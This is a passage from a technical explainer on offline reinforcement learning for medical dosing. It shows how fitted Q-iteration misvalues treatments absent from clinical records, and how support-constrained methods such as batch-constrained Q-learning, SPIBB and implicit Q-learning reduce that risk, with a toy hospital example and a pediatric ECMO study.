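More detailed records make the problem worse. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that, in several settings, if every patient has at least a fixed minimum probability of receiving each treatment, the difference between treated and untreated patients, averaged across all measurements, must shrink towards zero as the number of measurements grows. This is implausible in a hospital where sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment.

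Under a weaker requirement, the records need to cover only the policy we want to use. In an example from Ring and Schomaker, a rule gives women 5 grams of a drug and men 3 grams. To evaluate it, we need records of women who took 5 grams and men who took 3, but we don't need records of women who took 3. Clinical records are much more likely to meet this requirement. Steier (2025) explains in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that if they do not, and the ratio for the intended policy is infinite, no method can consistently improve on past practice without further assumptions.

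Such assumptions can sometimes replace records. Lin and colleagues give a two-state example in which every action of the learned policy lies outside the support, yet a small enough error on the recorded actions guarantees a small error on the new ones. Their proof requires the policy's actions to be smooth and the records to be informative about the relevant differences in value. We would need medical knowledge to justify such assumptions for an untried drug dose, because there are no outcomes to test them against.

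### Why an action may be absent

Dose 2 could be missing because clinicians know that it damages the heart. It could also be a new formulation introduced after the hospital collected its data, or require an infusion pump that the hospital does not own. The count is zero in each case, but the sensible response differs. Clinicians should refuse a dose they know to be harmful, while a promising new one may deserve a trial. If the hospital lacks the pump, the recommendation is useless there but might be right elsewhere.

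It is hard to tell from the data even whether an unseen action was possible. In the example from Zivich and colleagues, the 15 treated patients could come from a population in which leaving such patients untreated is impossible, or from one in which it happens 1 percent of the time. They call the second case bad luck, but at that rate all 15 would be treated in 86 percent of samples, so only background knowledge can distinguish the two cases.

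Yousuf and colleagues removed the 25,010 missing combinations of ventilator settings from their policy's options, assuming that clinicians avoid them because they are unsafe. This is plausible for very small breaths with very little oxygen, but clinicians are unlikely to have judged all 25,010 dangerous, and some may never have been needed. The data also came from several hospitals in Europe and the United States, so a treatment can have support in the data even if the hospital using the program cannot provide it.

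### Unseen or confounded

Confounding, which arises when the state leaves out something like how sick the patients were, is a different problem from an unseen action and can affect even an action with thousands of records. More records of the same kind would make a confounded estimate more precise but no more accurate. Records of similar patients who received the missing treatment would start to fill a gap in support. Researchers can look for such gaps in the data, although Smit and colleagues warn that this is complicated when treatment changes over time. However, researchers cannot verify from the data that they have measured every confounder.

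*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adding patient characteristics usually makes it more plausible that the analysis has accounted for confounding, but also makes treatment more predictable and overlap less likely. For the woman with kidney failure, leaving kidney function out of the state may bias the comparison between dose 0 and dose 1, because the patients with kidney failure all received dose 1. Including it removes that bias but leaves no similar patients who received dose 0.

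## Why fitted Q-iteration does not penalise unseen actions

Doses 0 and 2 are both unseen for the 84-year-old woman with kidney failure. Fitted Q-iteration still gives each a Q-value and compares it with dose 1's as if all three were equally reliable. Six premises explain why, and each holds only under certain conditions.

1. The loss counts only recorded pairs of state and action. The regression minimises its error on the transitions, so its estimate for an unseen action can take any value without making the fit worse. This is true unless the designer adds a term to the loss that covers other actions.
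2. The regression returns a value everywhere. Ernst and colleagues want it to do so, because its job is to generalise to "any unseen state-action pair". Standard regression methods have no option to leave an estimate blank.
3. The maximum ranges over all actions, both in the Bellman target and in the greedy policy. This is true if the program considers the same list of doses for every patient.
4. A maximum favours estimates that err upwards. This requires errors that differ between doses, because adding the same amount to every value would leave the ranking unchanged.
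5. The next round copies the error to earlier states. This requires recorded patients who went on to reach the state where the error lies.
6. No new data corrects the error. This is true as long as learning is offline.

Together, the first three premises mean that fitted Q-iteration compares a guess with an estimate based on 100 patients as if both were equally reliable. The guess may be too low or too high. The other three premises explain why guesses that are too high do more damage, and why the damage lasts.

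### An unseen dose in the small example

Suppose 55 percent of patients in shock would die on dose 2. Its true value is then −0.55, far worse than dose 1 at −0.30, but none of the 220 transitions shows this. The regression in this example averages the targets in each row of a table, and the row for dose 2 has no targets. The loss is therefore the same whether that row contains 0, −0.55 or 1,000. A typical program fills the table with zeros at the start and overwrites only the rows that have records, so dose 2 keeps its initial value of 0.

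The last column below gives the true values if everyone who goes into shock receives dose 2, assuming the death rates in the records are the true ones.

| State | Dose | Patients | Q-value after round one | Q-value after round two | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0 | 20 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Shock | 1 | 100 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Shock | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Low blood pressure | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
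| Low blood pressure | 1 | 50 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

With this reward, a value of 0 means no chance of dying, so the greedy policy recommends dose 2 to every patient in shock. In round two, a transition from low blood pressure into shock has a target of 0, the same as a transition home, instead of −0.30. The values of the two doses for low blood pressure now differ only because two patients died straight after dose 1, so the preferred dose changes from dose 1 to dose 0, which sends 60 percent of patients into shock instead of 20 percent.

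For a patient who starts with low blood pressure, the method predicts a 0 percent chance of death under the learned policy. The true chance is 60 percent of 55 percent, or 33 percent. A policy that used only the best recorded doses would give dose 1 in both states, and 10 percent of these patients would die. Under the clinicians, who gave each dose to half of the patients with low blood pressure and lost 35 percent of those in shock, 16 percent would die, about half the learned policy's rate.

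One of the two bad recommendations is dose 0 for low blood pressure, which has 50 precedents in the records. A clinician who looked it up would not notice the gap in the data, because the missing records concern a later decision.

### How the reward changes the result

Now suppose the designers score survival as +1 and death as 0. Every patient's total reward rises by one, so the ranking of policies does not change. In shock, dose 0 is now worth 0.40 and dose 1 is worth 0.70. Dose 2 still has its initial value of 0, but 0 now means certain death, so the greedy policy never chooses it. In low blood pressure, dose 0 is worth 0.82 and dose 1 is worth 0.90. The policy gives dose 1 in both states, and its predicted death rate of 10 percent is correct.

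Both versions use the same records, algorithm and clinical goal, yet the death rate is 33 percent in one and 10 percent in the other. Keeping the original reward but starting the table at −1 would also have prevented the error. So when we call an unseen action "unpenalised", we mean that its value is arbitrary, not that the method always favours it. If dose 2 had saved nearly everyone, the method would still have rejected it under the survival reward.

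*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) proves that Q-learning with a table, trained on a fixed set of records, converges to the best values for an altered problem. In that problem, a recorded action leads to each next state as often as it did in the records, while an unseen action ends the process immediately and gives its initial value as the reward. In the hospital example, giving dose 2 would end the patient's treatment with a reward of 0, which is also the reward for recovery. The proof concerns Q-learning, but it relies on the algorithm never updating table entries that have no records, which is also true of fitted Q-iteration with a table.

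Liu and colleagues assume that no Q-value can be negative, which makes 0 the most pessimistic estimate possible. Their method assigns 0 to actions with too little support. A designer who copied that rule into a program that scores death as −1 would give unsupported actions the most optimistic value possible.

The sepsis reward used by Gottesman and colleagues is 100 for survival and −100 for death, so a value of 0 corresponds to an even chance of survival. A table-based program that gave unseen doses a value of 0 would therefore recommend them only for the sickest patients, those more likely to die than survive on every recorded dose.

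### What the regression does with a gap

Most programs use a regression that generalises between doses, so the value of an unseen dose depends on the shape of the fitted function. In shock, a straight line through −0.60 at dose 0 and −0.30 at dose 1 reaches 0 at dose 2 and +0.30 at dose 3. The last value is impossible because it implies a 130 percent chance of survival. If dose 3 were available, the method would assign shock a higher value than recovery. Dose 0 for low blood pressure would then have a value of +0.18 and dose 1 only +0.02, because dose 0 leads to shock more often.

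A regression tree instead gives doses 1 and 2 the same value, −0.30. It can separate dose 0 from dose 1, but it has no records with which to separate dose 1 from dose 2, so both fall into the same group.

| Regression | Dose 2 in shock, death scored −1 | Dose 2 in shock, survival scored +1 | Recommended dose in shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of averages | 0 | 0 | Dose 2 with the first reward, dose 1 with the second |
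| Straight line | 0 | 1.00 | Dose 2 with either reward |
| Tree | −0.30 | 0.70 | A tie between doses 1 and 2 with either reward |
| True value | −0.55 | 0.45 | Dose 1 |

Changing the reward fixes the table but not the line, which shifts up with the data and still ranks dose 2 highest. The line would be right if each extra unit of the drug helped as much as the last, but we cannot tell from two recorded doses where the drug starts to do harm.

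With the tree, the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. If it takes the first dose on its list, the patient gets dose 1 and no harm follows. If it always takes the higher dose, 15 percent of patients who start with low blood pressure will die, although the method predicts 10 percent.

A more flexible regression may increase the overestimation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) built a test with ten actions that all had the same true value in each state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at a set of states, leaving out two neighbouring states that differed from action to action. The highest of the ten estimates was still above the true value almost everywhere. When they used a polynomial flexible enough to pass through every data point, the estimates for the omitted states got worse and the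 overestimation grew. A close fit to the recorded patients is therefore no evidence that a model estimates the values of unseen actions well.

### Why trees are not a safe choice

Trees may still estimate an unseen action's value from patients who were in a different state or received a different treatment. Because trees only average targets, they cannot predict a 130 percent chance of survival, but this does not ensure that the targets come from comparable patients.

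Fujimoto and colleagues show this with a method that, like a tree, only averages. Their example has two states and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and every other choice earns nothing. The records contain just two transitions, both from the optimal policy, which alternates between the states by taking action 1 in the first and action 0 in the second. The method estimates each action's value from the records of that action. Each action has only one record, so its estimated value is the same in both states. With a discount factor of 0.95, the estimates are about 10.3 for action 1 and 9.7 for action 0. The greedy policy therefore takes action 1 in both states, although action 1 earns nothing in the second state and the records for that state contain only the correct action, action 0.

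The same thing can happen with a drug that clinicians give only to patients who are likely to do well on it. If the program fits a separate model for each drug, it uses the average outcome of those patients as the estimate for everyone, including the patients clinicians chose not to give the drug. The value of −0.60 for dose 0 has the same fault when the program applies it to the woman with kidney failure. It might be close to the truth, but it isn't based on data from patients like her.

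### How the maximum selects errors

Suppose several doses work equally well, and each estimated value differs from the truth by an independent, normally distributed error. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the truth, and the highest of 25 about 1.97. On the sepsis scale from −100 to 100, errors with a standard deviation of 10 points would make the highest-valued of 25 doses look, on average, almost 20 points better than it is.

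The errors do not need to be normal or independent for this to happen. If the true values are equal and the errors sum to zero without all being zero, at least one error must be positive, so the maximum is too high. As van Hasselt and colleagues prove, with $m$ actions and a root-mean-square error of $e$, the maximum exceeds the truth by at least

$$\frac{e}{\sqrt{m-1}}$$

This minimum falls as the number of actions rises, but they explain that the typical overestimate grows. The overestimate is smaller if one dose is clearly better than the rest, because modest errors then do not change which estimate is highest.

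For recorded doses, the errors shrink as data accumulate. With 100 patients, the estimate for dose 1 in shock has a standard error of about 0.046, and with 10,000 it would be about 0.005. The error for dose 2 in the table is 0.55 in both cases. Fujimoto and colleagues use the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic values that arise when the policy selects actions that the records do not cover. They point out that these errors can be positive or negative. Taking the maximum tends to favour positive errors, which produces a persistent overestimate.

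Overestimation can do harm even when a program can collect new data. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained the deep Q-network on Atari video games and compared its predicted values with the rewards its policies earned. In the six games they plotted, the predictions consistently ended up too high. In two of those games the overestimates were extreme, and the network's scores fell when the overestimation began.

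### Double Q-learning

The standard remedy for this bias is double Q-learning, which learns two sets of Q-values from different parts of the data. It uses one set to choose the best action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the first set overestimates a dose by chance, the second probably will not. In the test with equal actions and independent normal errors, van Hasselt and colleagues found that this removed the bias. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) notes that, under suitable assumptions, the method overcorrects and slightly underestimates the maximum.

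The neural-network version of double Q-learning usually takes its second value estimate from an older copy of the same network, so the errors in the two estimates are not fully independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this version as only partly reducing the overestimation bias.

Even two independent sets of values would not solve the problem of dose 2, because both would make the same mistake. Suppose we split the hospital's records in half at random and fit a straight line to each half. In both halves, dose 1 will usually look better than dose 0, so both lines will rise and put dose 2 at about 0. If we use the first line to choose a dose and the second to evaluate it, we will choose dose 2 and again value it at about 0, as if it were safe. With tables, both copies would contain the initial value for dose 2. Double Q-learning removes errors that differ between the two sets,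 but the error for an unseen dose comes from the shape of the regression or the starting value, which both sets share.

### How the error reaches earlier decisions

In the small example, an error about shock changed the treatment of patients who were not in shock. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe this process with an inequality:

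$$\zeta_k(s,a)\;\le\;\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $\zeta_k(s,a)$ is the total error in the Q-value after round $k$, relative to the value under the best possible policy. The term $\delta_k(s,a)$ is the error the regression adds in that round, and the last term is the discounted error from the next state. Kumar and colleagues expect $\delta_k$ to be large for actions outside the records, because training never directly reduces it there.

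For low blood pressure, the regression in the example reproduces the average target exactly, so $\delta_k$ is zero. All of the error comes from shock. Checking how well the model fits its targets would therefore reveal no problem.

The error raises the value of dose 0 more than that of dose 1 because dose 0 leads to shock, the misjudged state, more often. At low blood pressure, dose 0 sends 60 percent of patients into shock, so its value is 0.33 too high (60 percent of 0.55) for the policy that patients will actually receive. Dose 1 sends 20 percent into shock, so its value is 0.11 too high. This difference changes the ranking. If both doses had sent equally many patients into shock, their values would have risen by the same amount and the ranking would have stayed the same.

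Discounting does little to reduce this error over a hospital stay. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 13 decisions, an error at the last decision still has 54 percent of its size when carried back to the first, if every patient follows the same path.

Kumar and colleagues also show errors spreading on a small grid. The goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the policy that produced the records mostly moves to the bottom right. Ordinary updates carried large errors from rarely visited squares into squares with plenty of data. When the fitted function also extrapolates, inflated targets can raise the next round's estimates for unseen actions, which then raise the targets again. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that this could make the values in fitted Q-iteration grow without limit.

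### Experiments with simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains one neural network to estimate Q-values and a second to choose the actions with the highest estimated Q-values. In each experiment, one DDPG program controlled the robot and collected the records, while another learned only from those records.

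| Experiment | Records for the second program | Result for the second program |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything the first program did during 1 million steps of training, with a lot of random variation added to its actions | It performed worse than the first program, and its value estimates were highly unstable |
| Concurrent | The same records as the first program, while both trained for 1 million steps | It performed much worse than the first program in every trial, and its value estimates diverged |
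| Imitation | 1 million steps from a program that had already finished training | It soon abandoned the expert's actions, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn |

The imitation experiment most resembles the situation in a hospital with good clinicians. Its records contained almost only expert behaviour, so the program had very little evidence about other actions. It overestimated the value of those actions and switched to them. Copying the records would have worked far better.

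The concurrent experiment is the most surprising because both programs learned from the same data with the same algorithm. They differed in their initial networks and in which of them controlled the robot. When the first program overvalued an action, it tried that action and recorded the disappointing result. If the second program overvalued an action that the first had no reason to try, nothing in the shared records would correct the error.

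Missing actions may not explain everything that went wrong. The random variation in the final buffer experiment was meant to give broad coverage, yet the values were still unstable. Fujimoto and colleagues name two further sources of extrapolation error. A finite set of records gives a distorted picture of how often each action leads to each next state. The regression also gives most weight to the situations most common in the records, which may not be the ones the new policy will encounter. Neural networks can be unstable for other reasons, and these experiments do not measure how much each cause contributed.

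We also cannot infer from these results how often fitted Q-iteration would fail in a hospital. DDPG chooses from a continuous range of actions and trains a network to find the highest-valued ones, so it searches for overestimates more thoroughly than a maximum over 25 doses does. On the other hand, Hopper is a small problem by real-world standards.

A further test by Fujimoto and colleagues supports the view that coverage matters most. They trained standard DDPG on just 5,000 steps of completely random behaviour in two very simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, and it learned both. Random actions were enough to cover these small problems, so the algorithm rarely had to estimate values for actions missing from the data.

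### What the standard guarantee requires

Fitted Q-iteration does come with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that the records cover everything. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a clean version of it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and after enough rounds, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$v^{*}-v^{\hat\pi}\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

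The left side is the expected reward that patients lose by following the learned policy instead of the best one. On the right, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of transitions, and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of functions the regression can choose from. The symbol $\lesssim$ means the formula omits a constant factor. The result also requires Bellman completeness.

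The important term in the bound is $C$, the uniform coverage constant from the previous section. If clinicians never give dose 2 in shock, $C$ and the bound are both infinite, however many transitions the hospital collects. No policy can lose more than $V_{\max}$, so a bound above $V_{\max}$ adds no information.

Even with perfect coverage, the bound is weak for data of a realistic size. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first fraction is 400 times $V_{\max}$. With 250,000 transitions, about as many as in the sepsis data, $C=1$, only 1,000 candidate functions and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 2.5 times $V_{\max}$, ignoring the missing constant. Results in practice are usually much better than such worst-case bounds. An infinite bound also does not mean that the policy will be bad. In the small example, the survival reward produced the right policy despite the gap.

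Chen and Jiang show that some assumption like coverage is unavoidable. Unless we restrict how actions can lead from one state to another, some problems need a number of transitions that grows faster than any polynomial, even if we can choose the most favourable distribution of data.

### Whether more records would help

More records of the same kind would make the estimated values of recorded actions more precise, but they would add no data on unseen actions. If the hospital collected 22,000 transitions instead of 220 and clinicians still never gave dose 2, its value in the table would still be 0 and the greedy policy would still choose it.

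Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using expert records and another algorithm that pairs a policy network with learned Q-values. The learned policies earned negative total rewards, while their Q-values predicted very large positive ones. Larger datasets did not close this gap. It looks like overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a small dataset, but more data normally reduces overfitting.

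A somewhat larger dataset can make the policy worse. In a small simulated problem, Liu and colleagues ran several existing algorithms 100 times at each of several sample sizes. As the samples grew, the algorithms at first found the best policy less often, because rare events began to appear in the data and the algorithms relied on values estimated from very few cases. Only very large samples corrected the problem.

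The same thing could happen in the hospital example with the survival reward, under which the policy avoids dose 2 as long as nobody has received it. Suppose one patient in shock receives dose 2 and has a 45 percent chance of surviving. If she survives, the table's value for dose 2 rises from 0 to 1.00, and the policy recommends it for every patient in shock. After ten patients in shock have received dose 2, the chance that it still looks better than dose 1 is only about 3 percent. But if clinicians gave dose 2 to one in 1,000 patients in shock, the hospital would need records of about 10,000 of them to find ten who received it.

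## Restricting the choice to actions the records support

The simplest way to stop fitted Q-iteration from recommending an unseen action is to leave that action out of the comparison. A *support constraint* lets the maximum range only over actions with enough similar cases in the records. If $n_h(s,a)$ is again the number of similar cases and $m$ the smallest number we accept, the allowed actions and the Bellman target are

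$$\mathcal A_m(s)=\{a:\ n_h(s,a)\ge m\},\qquad y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal A_m(s'_i)}\hat Q_{N-1}(s'_i,a')$$

The policy then recommends the allowed action with the highest Q-value. The regression still returns a value for every action, but the program ignores the values of ruled-out actions. When no action has enough cases, the program can leave the decision to the clinician, but computing the target still requires a value for that state, and methods differ in how they supply it.

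### Limiting the target as well as the final choice

The program needs to exclude unsupported actions during training, because errors in their values spread through the targets to the values of other actions. Removing unsupported actions from the recommendations afterwards does not correct those other values.

In the small hospital example, suppose we require ten cases for an action to count as supported, and death again scores −1. Dose 2 in shock is then the only action without support.

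| Where the program applies the limit | Dose for low blood pressure | Dose in shock | Predicted deaths | True deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 2 | 0% | 33% |
| Final choice only | 0 | 1 | 0% | 18% |
| Target only | 1 | 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Target and final choice | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The death rates are for patients who start with low blood pressure. Restricting only the final choice to actions the records support rules out dose 2, but these patients still get dose 0 because the targets were computed as if shock were harmless. Of every 100 patients, 60 go into shock and 18 die, compared with 16 deaths under the clinicians' dosing.

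### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto and colleagues call their version of the rule *batch-constrained Q-learning*. In its simplest, tabular form, it allows an action in a state if the records contain that action in that state at least once. They prove that if each action always has the same result in a given state, and the records continue from every state they reach, the method finds the best policy that stays within the records. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

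Patients do not respond so predictably, and a single lucky survivor on dose 2 would be enough for the rule to allow it.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted the method to neural networks and a fixed list of actions. They train one network to imitate the behaviour policy and allow an action only if

$$\frac{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\hat\pi_b(a'\mid s)}>\tau$$

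where $\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)$ is the estimated probability that clinicians choose action $a$. A threshold $\tau$ of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, since such a network gives every action at least a tiny probability. At the other extreme, a threshold of 1 gives imitation. They used 0.3.

In shock, clinicians gave dose 1 to 100 patients and dose 0 to 20, so the ratio for dose 0 is 0.2 and a threshold of 0.3 excludes it. This does no harm here because dose 0 is worse. But the ratio would still be 0.2 if the hospital had 20,000 records of dose 0 and 100,000 of dose 1, and the rule would then exclude a treatment whose effects can be estimated very precisely from the records. The rule can also be too lenient. Both patients over 80 with shock and kidney failure received dose 1, so its ratio is 1 and the rule allows it based on two cases.

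The benchmark used nine Atari games and 10 million transitions from one partly trained program that sometimes took random actions. The batch-constrained method beat every other method in every game. On most games, however, it only matched the program that produced the records when that program ran without random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as closer to "robust imitation" than to true learning from a batch.

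### Filtering by how common the state is

Liu and colleagues turn their measure of support, the estimated frequency $\hat\mu(s,a)$ of a state and action together, into a filter. It multiplies each Q-value by 1 if that frequency is at least $b$ and by 0 otherwise, both in the target and in the final choice:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\zeta(s'_i,a')\,\hat Q_{N-1}(s'_i,a'),\qquad \zeta(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\hat\mu(s,a)\ge b\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

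An unsupported action therefore stays in the comparison with a value of 0, which is cautious only if no total reward can be negative. With death scored as −1, the example has the same 33 percent death rate as it does without the filter. The filter would even make the regression tree's estimates worse, by raising dose 2 from −0.30, level with dose 1, to 0. A designer who uses negative rewards should fill in the lowest total reward a patient could receive, or exclude unsupported actions from the maximum.

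In return, the filter gives a guarantee that does not require the records to cover everything. Let $\tilde\pi$ be any policy that rarely leaves the support, and $\epsilon_\zeta$ the discounted share of its decisions that do. After enough rounds, and with a regression that can represent every filtered target, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$v^{\tilde\pi}-v^{\hat\pi}\;\lesssim\;\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}+V_{\max}\,\epsilon_\mu+\Delta_{\tilde\pi}\right)+\frac{V_{\max}\,\epsilon_\zeta}{1-\gamma},\qquad C=\frac{U}{b}$$

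Here $\epsilon_\mu$ is the error in the estimated frequencies, and $U$ is an upper limit on how often any policy could visit a given state-action pair. The term $\Delta_{\tilde\pi}$ measures how far $\tilde\pi$ is from being the best choice under the filter. The other symbols mean the same as in the standard guarantee.

Here the designer sets $C$ through the threshold $b$, so a gap in the records no longer makes $C$ infinite. But the bound no longer compares the learned policy with the best possible policy, only with others that choose supported actions. If the best treatment is missing from the records, the bound doesn't limit how much worse the learned policy is than the best possible one.

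The bound is numerically no more useful than the standard one. If we required ten cases among the 250,000 sepsis transitions, $C$ could be as large as 25,000, and the bound would then be tens of thousands of times the largest possible total reward.

In simulations, the filter performed better than the theory guarantees. Liu and colleagues tested it on balancing a pole on a moving cart, using 10,000 transitions and varying the randomness in the recorded behaviour. It beat both plain fitted Q-iteration and simple copying of the recorded behaviour at every level of randomness. For each method, they reported results at the best of several thresholds, which they chose by running the policies in the simulator, something a hospital cannot do.

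### Falling back on what clinicians do

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, take a different approach to actions with few records. Instead of banning them, their method (SPIBB) keeps them exactly as common as they were under the behaviour policy. The learned policy can move probability only between actions with at least $N_\wedge$ records. If $\mathcal B(s)$ is the set of actions with fewer records in state $s$, the Bellman target is

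$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'\in\mathcal B(s'_i)}\pi_b(a'\mid s'_i)\,\hat Q(s'_i,a')+\gamma\Bigl(\sum_{a'\notin\mathcal B(s'_i)}\pi_b(a'\mid s'_i)\Bigr)\max_{a'\notin\mathcal B(s'_i)}\hat Q(s'_i,a')$$

The first sum covers the rare actions at their usual probabilities. The last term gives all the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions.

With a threshold of 10, the method recommends dose 1 in both states of the example. Dose 2 has too few records, and because clinicians never chose it, its probability stays at zero. With a threshold of 50, dose 0 in shock also has too few records, so one patient in six still receives it. The value of shock becomes

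$$\tfrac16\times(-0.60)+\tfrac56\times(-0.30)=-0.35$$

Patients with low blood pressure still get dose 1, and 11 percent of them die, compared with 10 percent at the lower threshold. At thresholds above 50, the policy always makes the same choice as the clinicians, and 16 percent die.

The method never does much worse than the clinicians, if its assumptions hold. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss compared with the behaviour policy is no more than

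$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\bigl(\hat v^{\hat\pi}-\hat v^{\pi_b}\bigr)$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The bracket is the improvement that the method estimates from the records. A higher threshold shrinks the first term, but it also leaves less room for improvement.

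Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. In the example with a threshold of 50, this variant would stop giving dose 0 in shock. It lacks the original method's guarantee, but in their experiments it was even safer and usually performed better.

The guarantee assumes that we know the behaviour policy, which a hospital can only estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for an estimated policy when the number of states is finite. Liu and colleagues are less comfortable with using an estimate, because the method relies on the estimated probabilities where there are few records. Two patients over 80 with kidney failure both received dose 1, but that is poor evidence that clinicians would always choose it for such patients.

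### Never asking about unseen actions

All of these methods need a rule for which actions count as supported. *Implicit Q-learning*, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced, does without one by using only the Q-values of recorded actions during training. It learns a separate value $V(s)$ for each state by minimising

$$\sum_i L_\tau\bigl(\hat Q(s_i,a_i)-V(s_i)\bigr),\qquad L_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u^2&\text{if }u\ge 0\\(1-\tau)u^2&\text{if }u<0\end{cases}$$

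The Bellman target is then $r_i+\gamma V(s'_i)$, with no maximum over actions. The setting $\tau$ is different from the threshold in batch-constrained Q-learning. At $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is ordinary least squares and $V$ is the average Q-value of the actions clinicians took. Above 0.5, the loss gives more weight to recorded actions with high Q-values, and the resulting $V$ is called an *expectile*. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest Q-value among the recorded actions.

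In shock, the records contain 20 Q-values of −0.60 and 100 of −0.30. The method gives shock a value of −0.35 when $\tau$ is 0.5, about −0.32 when it is 0.7 and about −0.31 when it is 0.9. The value the regression would have returned for dose 2 does not affect any of these numbers.

The separate value function also keeps lucky outcomes from distorting the estimates. Eight patients in shock recovered on dose 0. If we applied the lopsided loss directly to patients' outcomes, those eight would inflate the value of a bad dose. Kostrikov and colleagues apply the loss only to Q-values, which already average over patients who did well and badly on the same dose.

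To produce a policy, the method imitates the clinicians but weights each recorded choice by $\exp(\beta(\hat Q(s,a)-V(s)))$. With $\beta$ at 0, it copies them and gives dose 1 to 83 percent of patients in shock, which rises to about 99 percent with $\beta$ at 10.

Implicit Q-learning is still vulnerable to small samples. A dose with one record counts as recorded, and if that patient happened to survive, a high $\tau$ will favour it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau = 0.7$ as a compromise between using the best recorded actions and avoiding errors from noise. The trained policy also returns action probabilities for every new patient, even one unlike any in the records.

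### Children on ECMO

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) keeps patients alive when their heart or lungs fail by pumping their blood through a machine that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. Few children need it, so records are scarce. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) added a support constraint to fitted Q-iteration and tested it on data from 78 children, averaging 80 hours per child.

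Every hour, the policy decides whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged each of four controls: blood flow through the machine, oxygen flow to the machine, the concentration of that oxygen, and the oxygen concentration in the ventilator. The reward is the change in a score for vital signs and blood tests, plus a term for brain injury. A child's first abnormal neurological assessment subtracts 5 points, a return to normal adds 5, and a new or persistent injury subtracts between 5 and 10.

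The method learns a separate policy for each control and fits a separate model (boosted regression trees) for each of the three actions. To measure support, it sorts the children's states into 100 clusters and counts how often clinicians took each action in each cluster. The regression uses the full measurements rather than the clusters. The method uses the SPIBB target and estimates the clinicians' action probabilities from the same counts. If no action in a cluster has enough records, the target averages the values of all three, weighted by those probabilities. The researchers tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 records.

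They split the children into three groups and, in rotation, trained on two and tested on the third. They scored each policy with *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which estimates a fixed policy's total reward from old records by the same kind of repeated regression. They also measured disagreement, the share of recorded hours in which the policy's preferred action differed from the clinician's. For comparison, they trained a model to imitate the clinicians.

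| Policy | FQE score | Disagreement with clinicians | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fitted Q-iteration | −0.18 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Constrained, threshold 5 | −3.04 | 20% | 0.65 |
| Constrained, threshold 10 | −3.56 | 11% | 0.63 |
| Constrained, threshold 15 | −3.56 | 9% | 0.63 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% | 0.50 |

The constraint removed most of the disagreement while keeping an estimated advantage of 1.28 points over imitation, about a quarter of the penalty for a first abnormal assessment. Plain fitted Q-iteration scored almost 3 points higher than the constrained version, but this lead may not be real because FQE can overvalue the same unseen actions as the method it evaluates. All the scores are negative, so a filter that assigned 0 to unsupported actions would have made those actions look better than the average result of any policy in the table.

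The disagreement rate counts every recommendation that differs from the clinician's choice, including those the records support. In the small example, the constrained policy recommends dose 1 to everyone. Clinicians gave a different dose to 70 of the 220 patients, so the disagreement is 32 percent, although every recommendation has at least 50 precedents. The unconstrained policy disagrees with the clinicians in 77 percent of cases, and 55 percent of its recommendations have no precedent. The 68 percent figure in the ECMO study likewise does not distinguish unseen recommendations from those that were merely less common. Clinicians usually leave the controls alone, so a policy that never changed anything would agree with them most of the time.

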